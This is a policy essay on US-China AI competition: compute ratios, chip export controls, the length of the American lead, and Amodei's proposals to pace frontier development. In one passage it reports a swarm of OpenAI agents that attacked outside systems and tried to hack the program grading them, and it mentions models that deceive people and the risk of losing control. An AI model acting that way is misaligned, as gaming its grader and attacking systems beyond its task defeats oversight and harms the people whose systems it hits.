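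Processors are also hard for China to make. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports estimates that the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, and that the share of usable chips is about a third of TSMC's.

*Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China. It puts the Chinese memory maker CXMT "one cycle, not one decade" behind South Korea's SK Hynix. Even if CXMT caught up technologically, China would still need to produce enormous volumes of memory. Epoch AI modeled an optimistic case in which China's capacity to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei's output in 2030 would then equal 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in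 2028.

### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios forecast the compute ratio between the two countries, counting all the chips that Chinese firms can use, not just Huawei's, wherever they are located.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. The compute ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. By 2030 the ratio falls to 5 if China struggles to expand its own chip production, or to 3 if China succeeds.

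In the second scenario, with strict enforcement and no H200 licences, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it rises to 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if production grows quickly.

China's own chip production matters so much in the strict scenario because Chinese firms have few other sources of compute. Suppose the United States has 120 units of compute and Chinese firms have 20, half from American chips and half from Chinese ones. The ratio is 6. Cutting off the American chips raises it to 12, and each doubling of Chinese production then halves it. If the American chips were still available, the first doubling would raise China's total only from 20 to 30, and the ratio would fall by a third, from 6 to 4.

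In 2030, Chinese firms have 20 percent as much compute as the United States under the deal if China's chip industry stays weak, and 33 percent if it expands successfully. Under strict enforcement, the figures are 6 and 20 percent. Strict enforcement therefore lowers China's relative compute by 13 or 14 percentage points, and a successful expansion of Chinese chipmaking raises it by about the same amount. Washington could enforce the controls for years and still end up with the same 20 percent it would have had under the deal with a weak Chinese chip industry.

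Epoch AI's figures make it look unlikely that China will reach 20 percent of the American total mostly with its own chips. China would probably have to do better than in Epoch AI's optimistic case, although other Chinese designers would add to Huawei's output. Rhodium Group expects an outcome between its two scenarios because it thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology advisers in the White House will keep the United States from committing fully to either. Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has not yet done.

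### Converting compute into months

A rough way to convert a compute ratio into time is to ask how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has today:

months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(growth in training compute per year)

If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so each doubling of the ratio adds six months of growth. At that rate, a ratio of 6 equals about 15 months of growth, and a ratio of 12 equals about 21.

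The assumed growth rate is close to current estimates. With McGuire's figure of 4.2 times a year, the two results are 15 and 21 months. Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, an automatically compiled reference page, puts growth at four to five times a year. Fivefold growth would shorten the results to about 13 and 18 months, so the exact rate makes little difference.

But testers put the actual lag at about four to eight months. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, credits the United States with seven times China's compute but a lead of only six to nine months. The formula predicts a lead of almost 17 months for that compute ratio.

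The difference exists partly because no company trains a model with a whole country's chips, and American compute is spread over more frontier developers and many more customers. Parrack puts the national ratio at 9 but the ratio between leading developers at 3.5, which the formula converts into 11 months.

Better training methods explain much of the rest. According to Longterm Wiki, the compute needed for the same result halves about every eight months. A given amount of compute is therefore 2.8 times as useful after a year, and with fourfold growth in compute, the frontier advances as if compute were growing 11-fold a year. Chinese developers who learn the new methods at the same time as American ones are behind only in chips. At the frontier's faster pace, a ratio of 3.5 puts them about six months behind, well within the measured range.

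| Compute ratio | Where it comes from | Months, counting compute only | Months, if both sides share new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rhodium Group, 2030: deal, strong Chinese production | 10 | 5 |
| 3.5 | Parrack, between leading developers | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | Rhodium Group, 2030: deal with weak production, or strict enforcement with strong production | 14 | 8 |
| 6 | Rhodium Group, before strict enforcement | 15 | 9 |
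| 12 | Rhodium Group, 2027: strict enforcement | 21 | 12 |
| 17 | Rhodium Group, 2030: strict enforcement, weak production | 25 | 14 |

The close match for 3.5 is partly luck. The halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months. American companies also keep some of their methods secret, which should make the lag longer, while distillation makes it shorter.

The official ratio may also be too high, since nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and says the low end is more likely. It cites ChinaTalk analysts' estimate of about one million, which would increase China's compute by at least 80 percent. If a ratio of 11 left out these rented chips, counting them would lower it to about 6.

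Developers obtain the chips for a model many months before they release it, so even perfect enforcement of the export controls from January 2027 would not have its full effect on Chinese models until 2028.

By this arithmetic, raising the ratio from 6 to 12 would add between three and a half and six months to the lag. Adding the four to eight months that testers have measured gives a lead of roughly eight to 14 months. Only the upper end of that range falls within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in. Anthropic also wants to stop distillation, and it expects a compute advantage to compound as models take over more of the research. Either could make up the difference, but a government could not count on tighter chip controls alone to produce a two-year lead.

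### Do the controls make China self-reliant sooner?

The most serious objection to the controls is that they create the industry they are meant to hold back. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei chips because they could buy better ones from Nvidia, but now they have no choice. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei's AI chip sales are on course to rise by at least 60 percent in 2026 and could reach $12 billion. In May, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to the news site Forkast.

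The shift away from Nvidia might be permanent. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a "de-Nvidia-fication" in which Chinese customers get used to local suppliers and programmers build everything on local software. If Washington lifted the controls later, they might not want to switch back.

Anthropic is right that China's chip programme predates the controls. Both the Made in China 2025 plan for advanced manufacturing and a national investment fund for chips are years older. But the controls could still have accelerated the programme. Government subsidies can pay for chip factories without persuading AI companies to buy what they make, and the controls pushed Chinese AI companies to buy domestic chips by restricting their access to foreign ones.

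The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a better reply, which is that Huawei already sells all the chips it can make. Its output depends on memory and advanced manufacturing equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict, so Nvidia's chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. The think tank estimates that if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, the American compute advantage over China would shrink to less than fourfold. If every American chip company sold comparable products, China could even gain a slight advantage.

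The H200, which Washington did approve, would also add substantially to China's compute. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales up to the legal limit would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. Selling the chips, as Huang recommends, would therefore give China the extra compute immediately, while the United States would not know for years whether China stays dependent.

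The supply argument is convincing for the next two or three years but weaker after that, because Chinese chipmakers' current profits and guaranteed orders pay for new factories. Huawei's software may improve sooner. Epoch AI, which is otherwise sceptical of Huawei's prospects, explains that Nvidia's software became so good partly because the best AI companies used it intensively and reported its faults. The controls now push demanding customers like these towards Huawei. The effect is small so far, and Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

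A rise in the share of AI chips that China makes itself does not necessarily contradict this evidence, because the share also rises when imports disappear. Forkast reports that Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to provide 55 percent of the country's AI chips in 2027, up from 17 percent in 2023, and to have more capacity than China needs by 2028. But China could make all its own chips and still have far less computing power than the United States, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario with weak production.

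### Efficiency, lost sales and retaliation

Critics also argue that the shortage of chips has led Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. In February 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* traced this argument to the success of DeepSeek's R1, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 with a fraction of the compute. Its base model, V3, used several new methods that made it much cheaper to train and run. If such methods can make up for a lack of chips, export controls achieve little.

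Anthropic answers that finding such methods also takes compute, and that a better method is more useful to whoever has more chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could adopt them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's rise to errors in the original rules, which had let Nvidia sell the H800. R1's success shows that the first version of the controls was badly designed, but it is weaker evidence about what a complete ban would do. Still, the table above suggests that critics are partly right. As long as both sides learn the same methods, a given chip shortage delays Chinese developers by fewer months when efficiency improves quickly.

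The controls once cost chip sellers a lot of revenue. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before they took effect. But sellers lose little when they can sell every chip elsewhere. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that AI companies planning new data centres keep running into the limits of chip manufacturing, and it quotes an executive at the chip designer Broadcom saying that TSMC was hitting its capacity limits. The Institute for Progress adds that in such a shortage, chips for China would come at the expense of customers in the United States and elsewhere. Once factories catch up with demand, sellers will no longer be able to make up for lost Chinese sales by selling those chips elsewhere.

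Leverage is a better argument for renting chips to China than for selling them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that Washington may have had a strategic reason for leaving cloud access unregulated. Renting gave the government some view of what Chinese companies were doing, kept American firms in the market and let Washington threaten to cut off access later. That threat is possible because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, unlike a chip that is already in Shanghai. But the renter keeps any model it has already trained, and the threat is useful only if Washington would carry it out. The November rule on remote access gives up some of this leverage in return for slowing China now.

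Beijing can also retaliate by withholding materials that other countries need to make advanced chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares the G7 countries and their partners with China at eight levels of the AI industry, from minerals to apps. It finds the G7 and its partners dominant in chips, cloud computing and digital services, but China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. Compute ratios don't account for the harm a cut-off of materials would cause. Advocates of controls can fairly answer that giving in once would invite Beijing to repeat the threat, but this strengthens the case for finding other suppliers before tightening the rules.

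### Why the effect is hard to measure

Critics quoted in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* complain that broad restrictions bring no "clearly defined or measurable security gains". They are right that nobody has measured the gains. Doing so would require knowing how good Chinese models would be today if the controls had never existed, which nobody can observe.

The controls have also never been fully in force. Besides the H800s, RAND describes processors that TSMC made illicitly for Huawei, with total computing power equal to about a million H100s. It also describes Chinese firms that built bridges from blacklisted chip factories to unlisted ones next door to use the equipment there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended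 up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, more than Huawei will produce in 2026.

Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Most of this gap could be innocent, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it went first, and the figures include ordinary servers. The prices of servers that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia are more suspicious, because they averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is what a server full of AI chips costs.

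With this much leakage, critics can cite a short lag as evidence that the controls don't work, while supporters can reply that nobody has properly tried them. A longer lag in 2027 would be almost as hard to interpret, because American companies are also cracking down on distillation and Beijing has turned away chips it could have bought.

Better data would answer part of this question. Cloud providers know how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, and BIS could require them to report it. If Chinese developers disclosed how many chips they used for each model, and where, researchers could see whether those with fewer chips fall behind. Data on Huawei's actual shipments and the output of China's memory factories would show which of Rhodium Group's scenarios is coming true.

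The November rule may also provide a natural experiment once its grace period for existing data centres ends in February 2027. Some Chinese developers depend heavily on chips rented abroad, while others own more chips in China. If the controls work, the developers that rent abroad should lose ground to the others over the following year. Since American companies are trying to stop both groups from distilling their models, a difference between the groups would be hard to explain by anything but access to chips.

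## Does a lead over China make it safe to slow down?

American developers are currently four to eight months ahead of China, so they can delay by roughly that long in total before China catches up. But the lead does not guarantee that they will spend this time on safety. Each developer's closest rivals are also American, so a company that slows down alone will fall behind them long before it falls behind China.

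### Amodei's three steps

Slowing down looks reckless if it lets China overtake the United States, and pointless if American companies keep racing each other. Amodei tried to address both problems in a three-step plan published in September 2026, though he does not insist on completing the steps in order.

The plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access to a frontier developer as its employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Without them, no company could be sure that a rival was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among the evaluators now working there.

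The next step is for frontier developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. Salib (2026) points out in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China is unlikely to accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

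Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them, so they cannot make the company fix the problems they find.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. The second is his alarm at the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his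 forecast, and the OpenAI incident alone does not establish it.

He also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models misbehave in these ways, and he thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to learn why and prevent it.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that intense competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

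### The five principles for legislation

In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article by a former Goldman Sachs analyst.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
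- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or an internal training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- A qualified agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

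The power to block training goes furthest. Parekh's second article, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), describes it as close to requiring a licence to train. This power would also answer much of Karpf's objection, because an evaluator's warning could lead an agency to stop the training.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. People would have some time to study a new model before it could help build its successor. Amodei calls this a speed limit rather than a ban, because he sees no reason to stop routine uses of AI in research.

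In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the compute that companies use for research on new capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds because they give a company a reason to make its models safer, which a limit on compute does not. Lifland favours compute caps. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. A cap would require fewer of these decisions, since counting chips is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

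The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a slowdown only if companies cross certain risk thresholds. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would then encourage any company that crossed one to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI through the economy. IFP points out that AI could still improve much faster under such a system than it does today. This conditional slowdown would give up less of the lead if the dangers turned out to be small, but it depends on noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

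### How much time a lead can buy

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a chosen capability level first appears in a country. By that definition, the benefit of a slowdown is the number of months it delays dangerous systems, and how much of the lead it uses up is easy to calculate.

If American developers work at a fraction f of full speed for T months, they delay new capabilities by (1 − f)T months. If China's pace doesn't change, the American lead shrinks by the same amount. For example, working at half speed for a year delays new capabilities by (1 − 0.5) × 12 = 6 months and shortens the lead by six months.

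China might not carry on as before, because some of its progress comes from copying American models. If a share d of the American slowdown passes on to China, then:

lead lost = (1 − f)(1 − d)T

If d is 0.5, running at half speed for a year shortens the lead by three months instead of six. If d were 1, slowing down would not shorten the lead at all, because a rival that could only copy would never catch up. The share could also be negative if Beijing saw an American slowdown as a chance to catch up and invested more. If d were −0.25, the same year would shorten the lead by seven and a half months.

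The table shows the longest delay that a lead allows, and the longest delay if the United States wants to keep six months of that lead for security.

| American lead | Longest delay if China is unaffected | Longest delay if half the slowdown passes on | Delay if China is unaffected and the US keeps six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | None |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 2 months |
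| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 18 months |

The four- and eight-month rows cover most of the lags that testers have measured, and the other two show the shortest and longest leads that Anthropic hopes to lock in. At today's lead, Amodei's extra year or two of safety research is possible only if the slowdown also delays China by a good part of that time.

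Export controls could also help by slowing China down. If controls held China to a fraction r of its former speed while American developers ran at a fraction f of theirs, the American lead would change by f − r months every month. American developers could then slow down as much as China without shrinking their lead, for as long as the controls worked. This is the best reason to combine pacing with controls, because a fixed lead would eventually run out if only American developers slowed down.

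Chip controls alone would probably have a modest effect. Judging from compute ratios, strict enforcement could add three and a half to six months to China's lag. If the lag grew by that much over two years, American developers could run at about 75 to 85 percent of full speed during those years and keep their present lead.

Stopping distillation could do more. If copying accounts for half of Chinese progress and Chinese developers could not replace it, they would fall to half speed, and American developers could also slow to half speed without losing any of their lead. But if Chinese developers learned to do without American models, the lead would stop growing, and an American slowdown would no longer slow China down.

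Amodei argues that the United States has other ways of restraining China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. No figure in the table is large enough to allow the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary.

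Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. A protected lead might give American developers enough time if a year or two of extra work would solve most of the problem. But if the work takes a decade, China would catch up before they finished, even if they started with a 24-month lead.

### What Anthropic's delay buys

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. The company had planned to start in November and will now wait until at least January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision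 and that Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. AI Futures Project's model estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. By the formula above, that equals running at about 94 percent of full speed for six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

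The estimate is so low because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Anthropic can still test new methods, improve its existing models and use AI to speed up the work, so it will start pretraining in January with better methods than it had in November.

Both descriptions of the delay can be correct, because six weeks could lose Anthropic customers and prestige even if it hardly changes when the first dangerous system appears. Anthropic wants the time to make its next model safer, and the estimate doesn't measure that benefit. A model with well-protected parameters could be worth far more than three days of delay.

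As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can still use the model during that time. According to AI Futures Project, the wait would matter more than the six-week delay if developers kept it up throughout AI's takeover of AI research.

| Measure | Delay before AI matches top human AI researchers | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
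|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If China's progress was unaffected, a law like this could therefore use up most or all of a four-to-eight-month lead by the time AI could do nearly all office work. Lifland would like an even longer waiting period.

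Other measures also slow Anthropic down, though their effect is harder to measure. The company moved dozens of technical staff from building models to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, and it limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The release pause and the pretraining delay address different risks, although some news reports treated them as a single decision. The pause protects the public from misuse, while the delay affects when a more capable model exists.

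### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formalizes the idea that a lead lets a developer take more precautions. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

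Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number μ determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, the most skilled team will probably win even if it is careful.

How careful the teams are depends on what they know. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, every team chooses

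s = μ / (n × e),

up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c / (ne − e + 1), with the same maximum. If all the skills are public, the leader can afford precautions up to

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e is 1, it can choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. Any more caution would let its rival overtake it. If e is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make its expected payoff less than 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the rival 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake.

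Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead fits the case of maximum enmity, in which each side considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the rival also fears a disaster and could accept losing, the leader can be more careful than its lead alone would allow.

The next table gives the average risk of disaster in four cases, assuming the leader takes all the precautions it can afford.

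| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 30% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, but it is safer when skill matters more. Surprisingly, information also increases the risk. A team that knows it is just ahead or just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know its position has to consider that it might have won anyway. This is a problem for embedded evaluators and public capability tests if they reveal how close the competitors are. But the teams in the model cannot make promises to one another, so the model leaves out the main benefit of evaluators, which is to check whether companies keep their promises.

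In the model, export controls could also backfire. They are meant to increase the lead, Δ, but they could also increase the follower's enmity, which limits how careful the leader can be. To take invented numbers, if controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's maximum safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.375. It therefore matters how Beijing would react to a large American lead, a question that Bauschard thinks Amodei neglects.

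None of the percentages are forecasts. The model assumes that there is a single prize, that everyone suffers equally from a disaster and that each team decides only once how careful to be. It also assumes that nobody can steal or copy the leader's work and that every precaution slows a team down, although in reality some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell.

### Later models and the price of compute

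Two later models relax some of these assumptions. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models developers who repeatedly choose between a safe, slow method and a fast, risky one. It found that the length of the race is crucial. If one developer can dominate soon, those who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, and regulation can help. If the race will last a long time, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. People who expect recursive self-improvement within a year or two believe the race is short, so they have reason to support regulation.

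*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, both of which require compute. In the model, when all developers are alike, making compute more expensive reduces the risk of disaster only if performance improves faster than safety as spending grows. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead.

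Smaller subsidies are less reliable. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more productive or safety-conscious than its rivals can often increase the danger. Chip controls work a little like a subsidy to American developers, since they make compute cheaper for them than for Chinese developers. The case for controls that produce a very large lead is therefore clearer in this model than the case for controls that add a few months. This result is theoretical and comes from computing outcomes for selected parameter values, and nobody has measured which values fit the real industry.

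### Would American developers use the lead for safety?

A lead lets developers be cautious without falling behind, but companies can also use it to earn more money and governments to gain more power. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", which means nobody is using the lead to slow down. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies breathing room to set rules for AI, but most of the benefits it describes are economic, diplomatic and military. It published the scenario four months before Amodei called for pacing.

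American companies did not slow down during their earlier long lead, when Chinese models took 14 months to pass GPT-4. Amodei can reply that the models were then too weak for extra time to be of much use. That is a fair answer about 2023, but no country has yet deliberately used a long lead to work on safety.

He also has a more general reply, which he calls the "race to the top". If one company adopts a safety practice that attracts good staff, its competitors will copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Safety would then help a company compete instead of slowing it down, contrary to what Armstrong and his co-authors assumed.

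Mowshowitz likes the effect but doubts that it is enough. A company influences the others more when it leads, but Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them is not worth the extra speed. Competing for recruits also encourages companies to adopt practices that applicants can see and admire, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

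### The closest rivals are American

Only the leading American developer has the full lead over China. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, but they are usually only a few months ahead of one another. A company that slows down by four months might stay ahead of every Chinese developer but fall from first to third among American developers.

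This also limits what one company can do for safety. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of China. If Anthropic stops work for six weeks, OpenAI passes it after a month. The pause therefore delays the frontier by only one month and shrinks the US lead over China from eight months to seven. If Anthropic had not been in front, its pause would not have delayed the frontier at all.

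In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when every team's skill is public, the leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is of the second team. If the top two teams are both American and only weeks apart, their lead over China does not affect the leader's caution. A long lead over China helps safety only if the American developers act like a single team.

A law imposing the waiting period and capability thresholds would bind every American frontier developer, so none would lose customers to a less careful competitor at home. This is why Amodei's second step matters more for slowing down than anything Anthropic does alone. It also explains why he asks Congress to restrict his own company, although the rules could benefit Anthropic commercially.

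There are some signs of voluntary coordination. Parekh reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours. OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that in September it had paused training of its most capable models, and Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence. But their proposal includes no waiting period, enforcement or role for government. OpenAI's pause is better evidence than the endorsements, because the company lost time by pausing, while executives risk little by endorsing an essay.

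### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the finished model without having to train it, run the experiments or collect the data. If a Chinese intelligence service stole the best American model, a 12-month lead in capability could disappear in a day. The time American developers had spent on safety would then have given China a chance to catch up.

Chip controls would limit the effects of China stealing an American model, though they would not prevent the theft. China would still need chips to run the stolen model for many users and to train a better one, so the United States could regain its lead with the next generation. Theft would do the most harm if a single model could speed up research enough to make up for a shortage of chips.

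This danger is also an argument for slowing down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal. It has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Even if most of these were minor, a company that has long stressed security apparently still had much work to do. A developer that trains a more capable model before doing this work creates a more valuable target with weaker protection.

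IFP recommends that the military, the intelligence agencies and CAISI agree on guidelines for protecting model parameters and test them in a government facility. This seems a sensible condition for relying on a lead, because a government that counts on being 12 months ahead needs to know that nobody has already stolen the models behind that lead.

### When a short lead could be decisive

Recursive self-improvement is the most serious challenge to the arithmetic, because it could make a lead of a few months far more valuable. Suppose an American developer fully automates its research six months before a Chinese developer does, and automation makes progress four times as fast. In those six months, the American developer makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old speed. If the Chinese developer then speeds up just as much, it is still six months behind, but the gap in capability is four times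 as large as it was before automation.

On this view, slowing down just before automation is dangerous. If the American developer waits six months, both countries start the fast phase together. If it doesn't wait, and the larger gap in capability lets the leader disable its rival's weapons or computer networks, the rival might never get the six months it needs to catch up.

The evidence for such a jump is mixed. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has over 99 percent of tasks automated by 2032. Anthropic's tests suggested that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP thinks even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, for example if developers run short of data. Constantin says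 Anthropic recently declared that AI had dramatically accelerated its research, by the company's own threshold.

The same acceleration would make racing more dangerous. IFP warns that automation could leave less time to prepare defences and reduce human oversight. Claude Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models. In the worst case, jumps of that size would come every week or even every day, and developers would have to decide whether each new model was safe while the next one was already building its successor. Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

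The belief that makes a short lead look decisive also implies that using the lead is riskier. A country that wins the race by automating research without adequate checks may end up with the most powerful system in the world and no reliable way to control it. Keeping the lead and moving fast makes sense if the risk of losing control is small, but a large risk makes being first much less valuable, and slowing down then makes sense even if the country loses some of its lead.

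Developers can use each month of lead only once, so it also matters when they slow down. Amodei's argument about 2023 suggests that safety research becomes more useful as models get closer to the dangerous level. That would favour saving most of the lead for the last months before full automation. But a government would have to recognise those months when they came, and companies would then be under the greatest pressure to continue. Lifland would start slowing down immediately, partly because he does not believe the problem will be solved within a year or two.

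## Does competition with China weaken safety rules at home?

Competition with China has weakened some safeguards, though less than critics fear. American officials have cited it to oppose federal and state regulation, with mixed success, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central safety promise because its rivals might not keep a similar one. That same year, though, Washington restricted two new models and OpenAI held one back because they feared what the models could do. Many of the disputed rules would shorten American developers' lead by a month at most, so competition with China is a serious objection mainly to rules that slow training and research.

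### China as a reason against regulation

President Biden had ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In July, the White House released its AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race". The plan recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that hold AI back, and that they consider a state's AI laws before awarding it AI-related funds. But it also assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

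The attempt to override state laws was less successful. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. In December, after Congress left a similar ban out of a defence bill, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money.

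An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept legislating. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists three transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He says such laws aim to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

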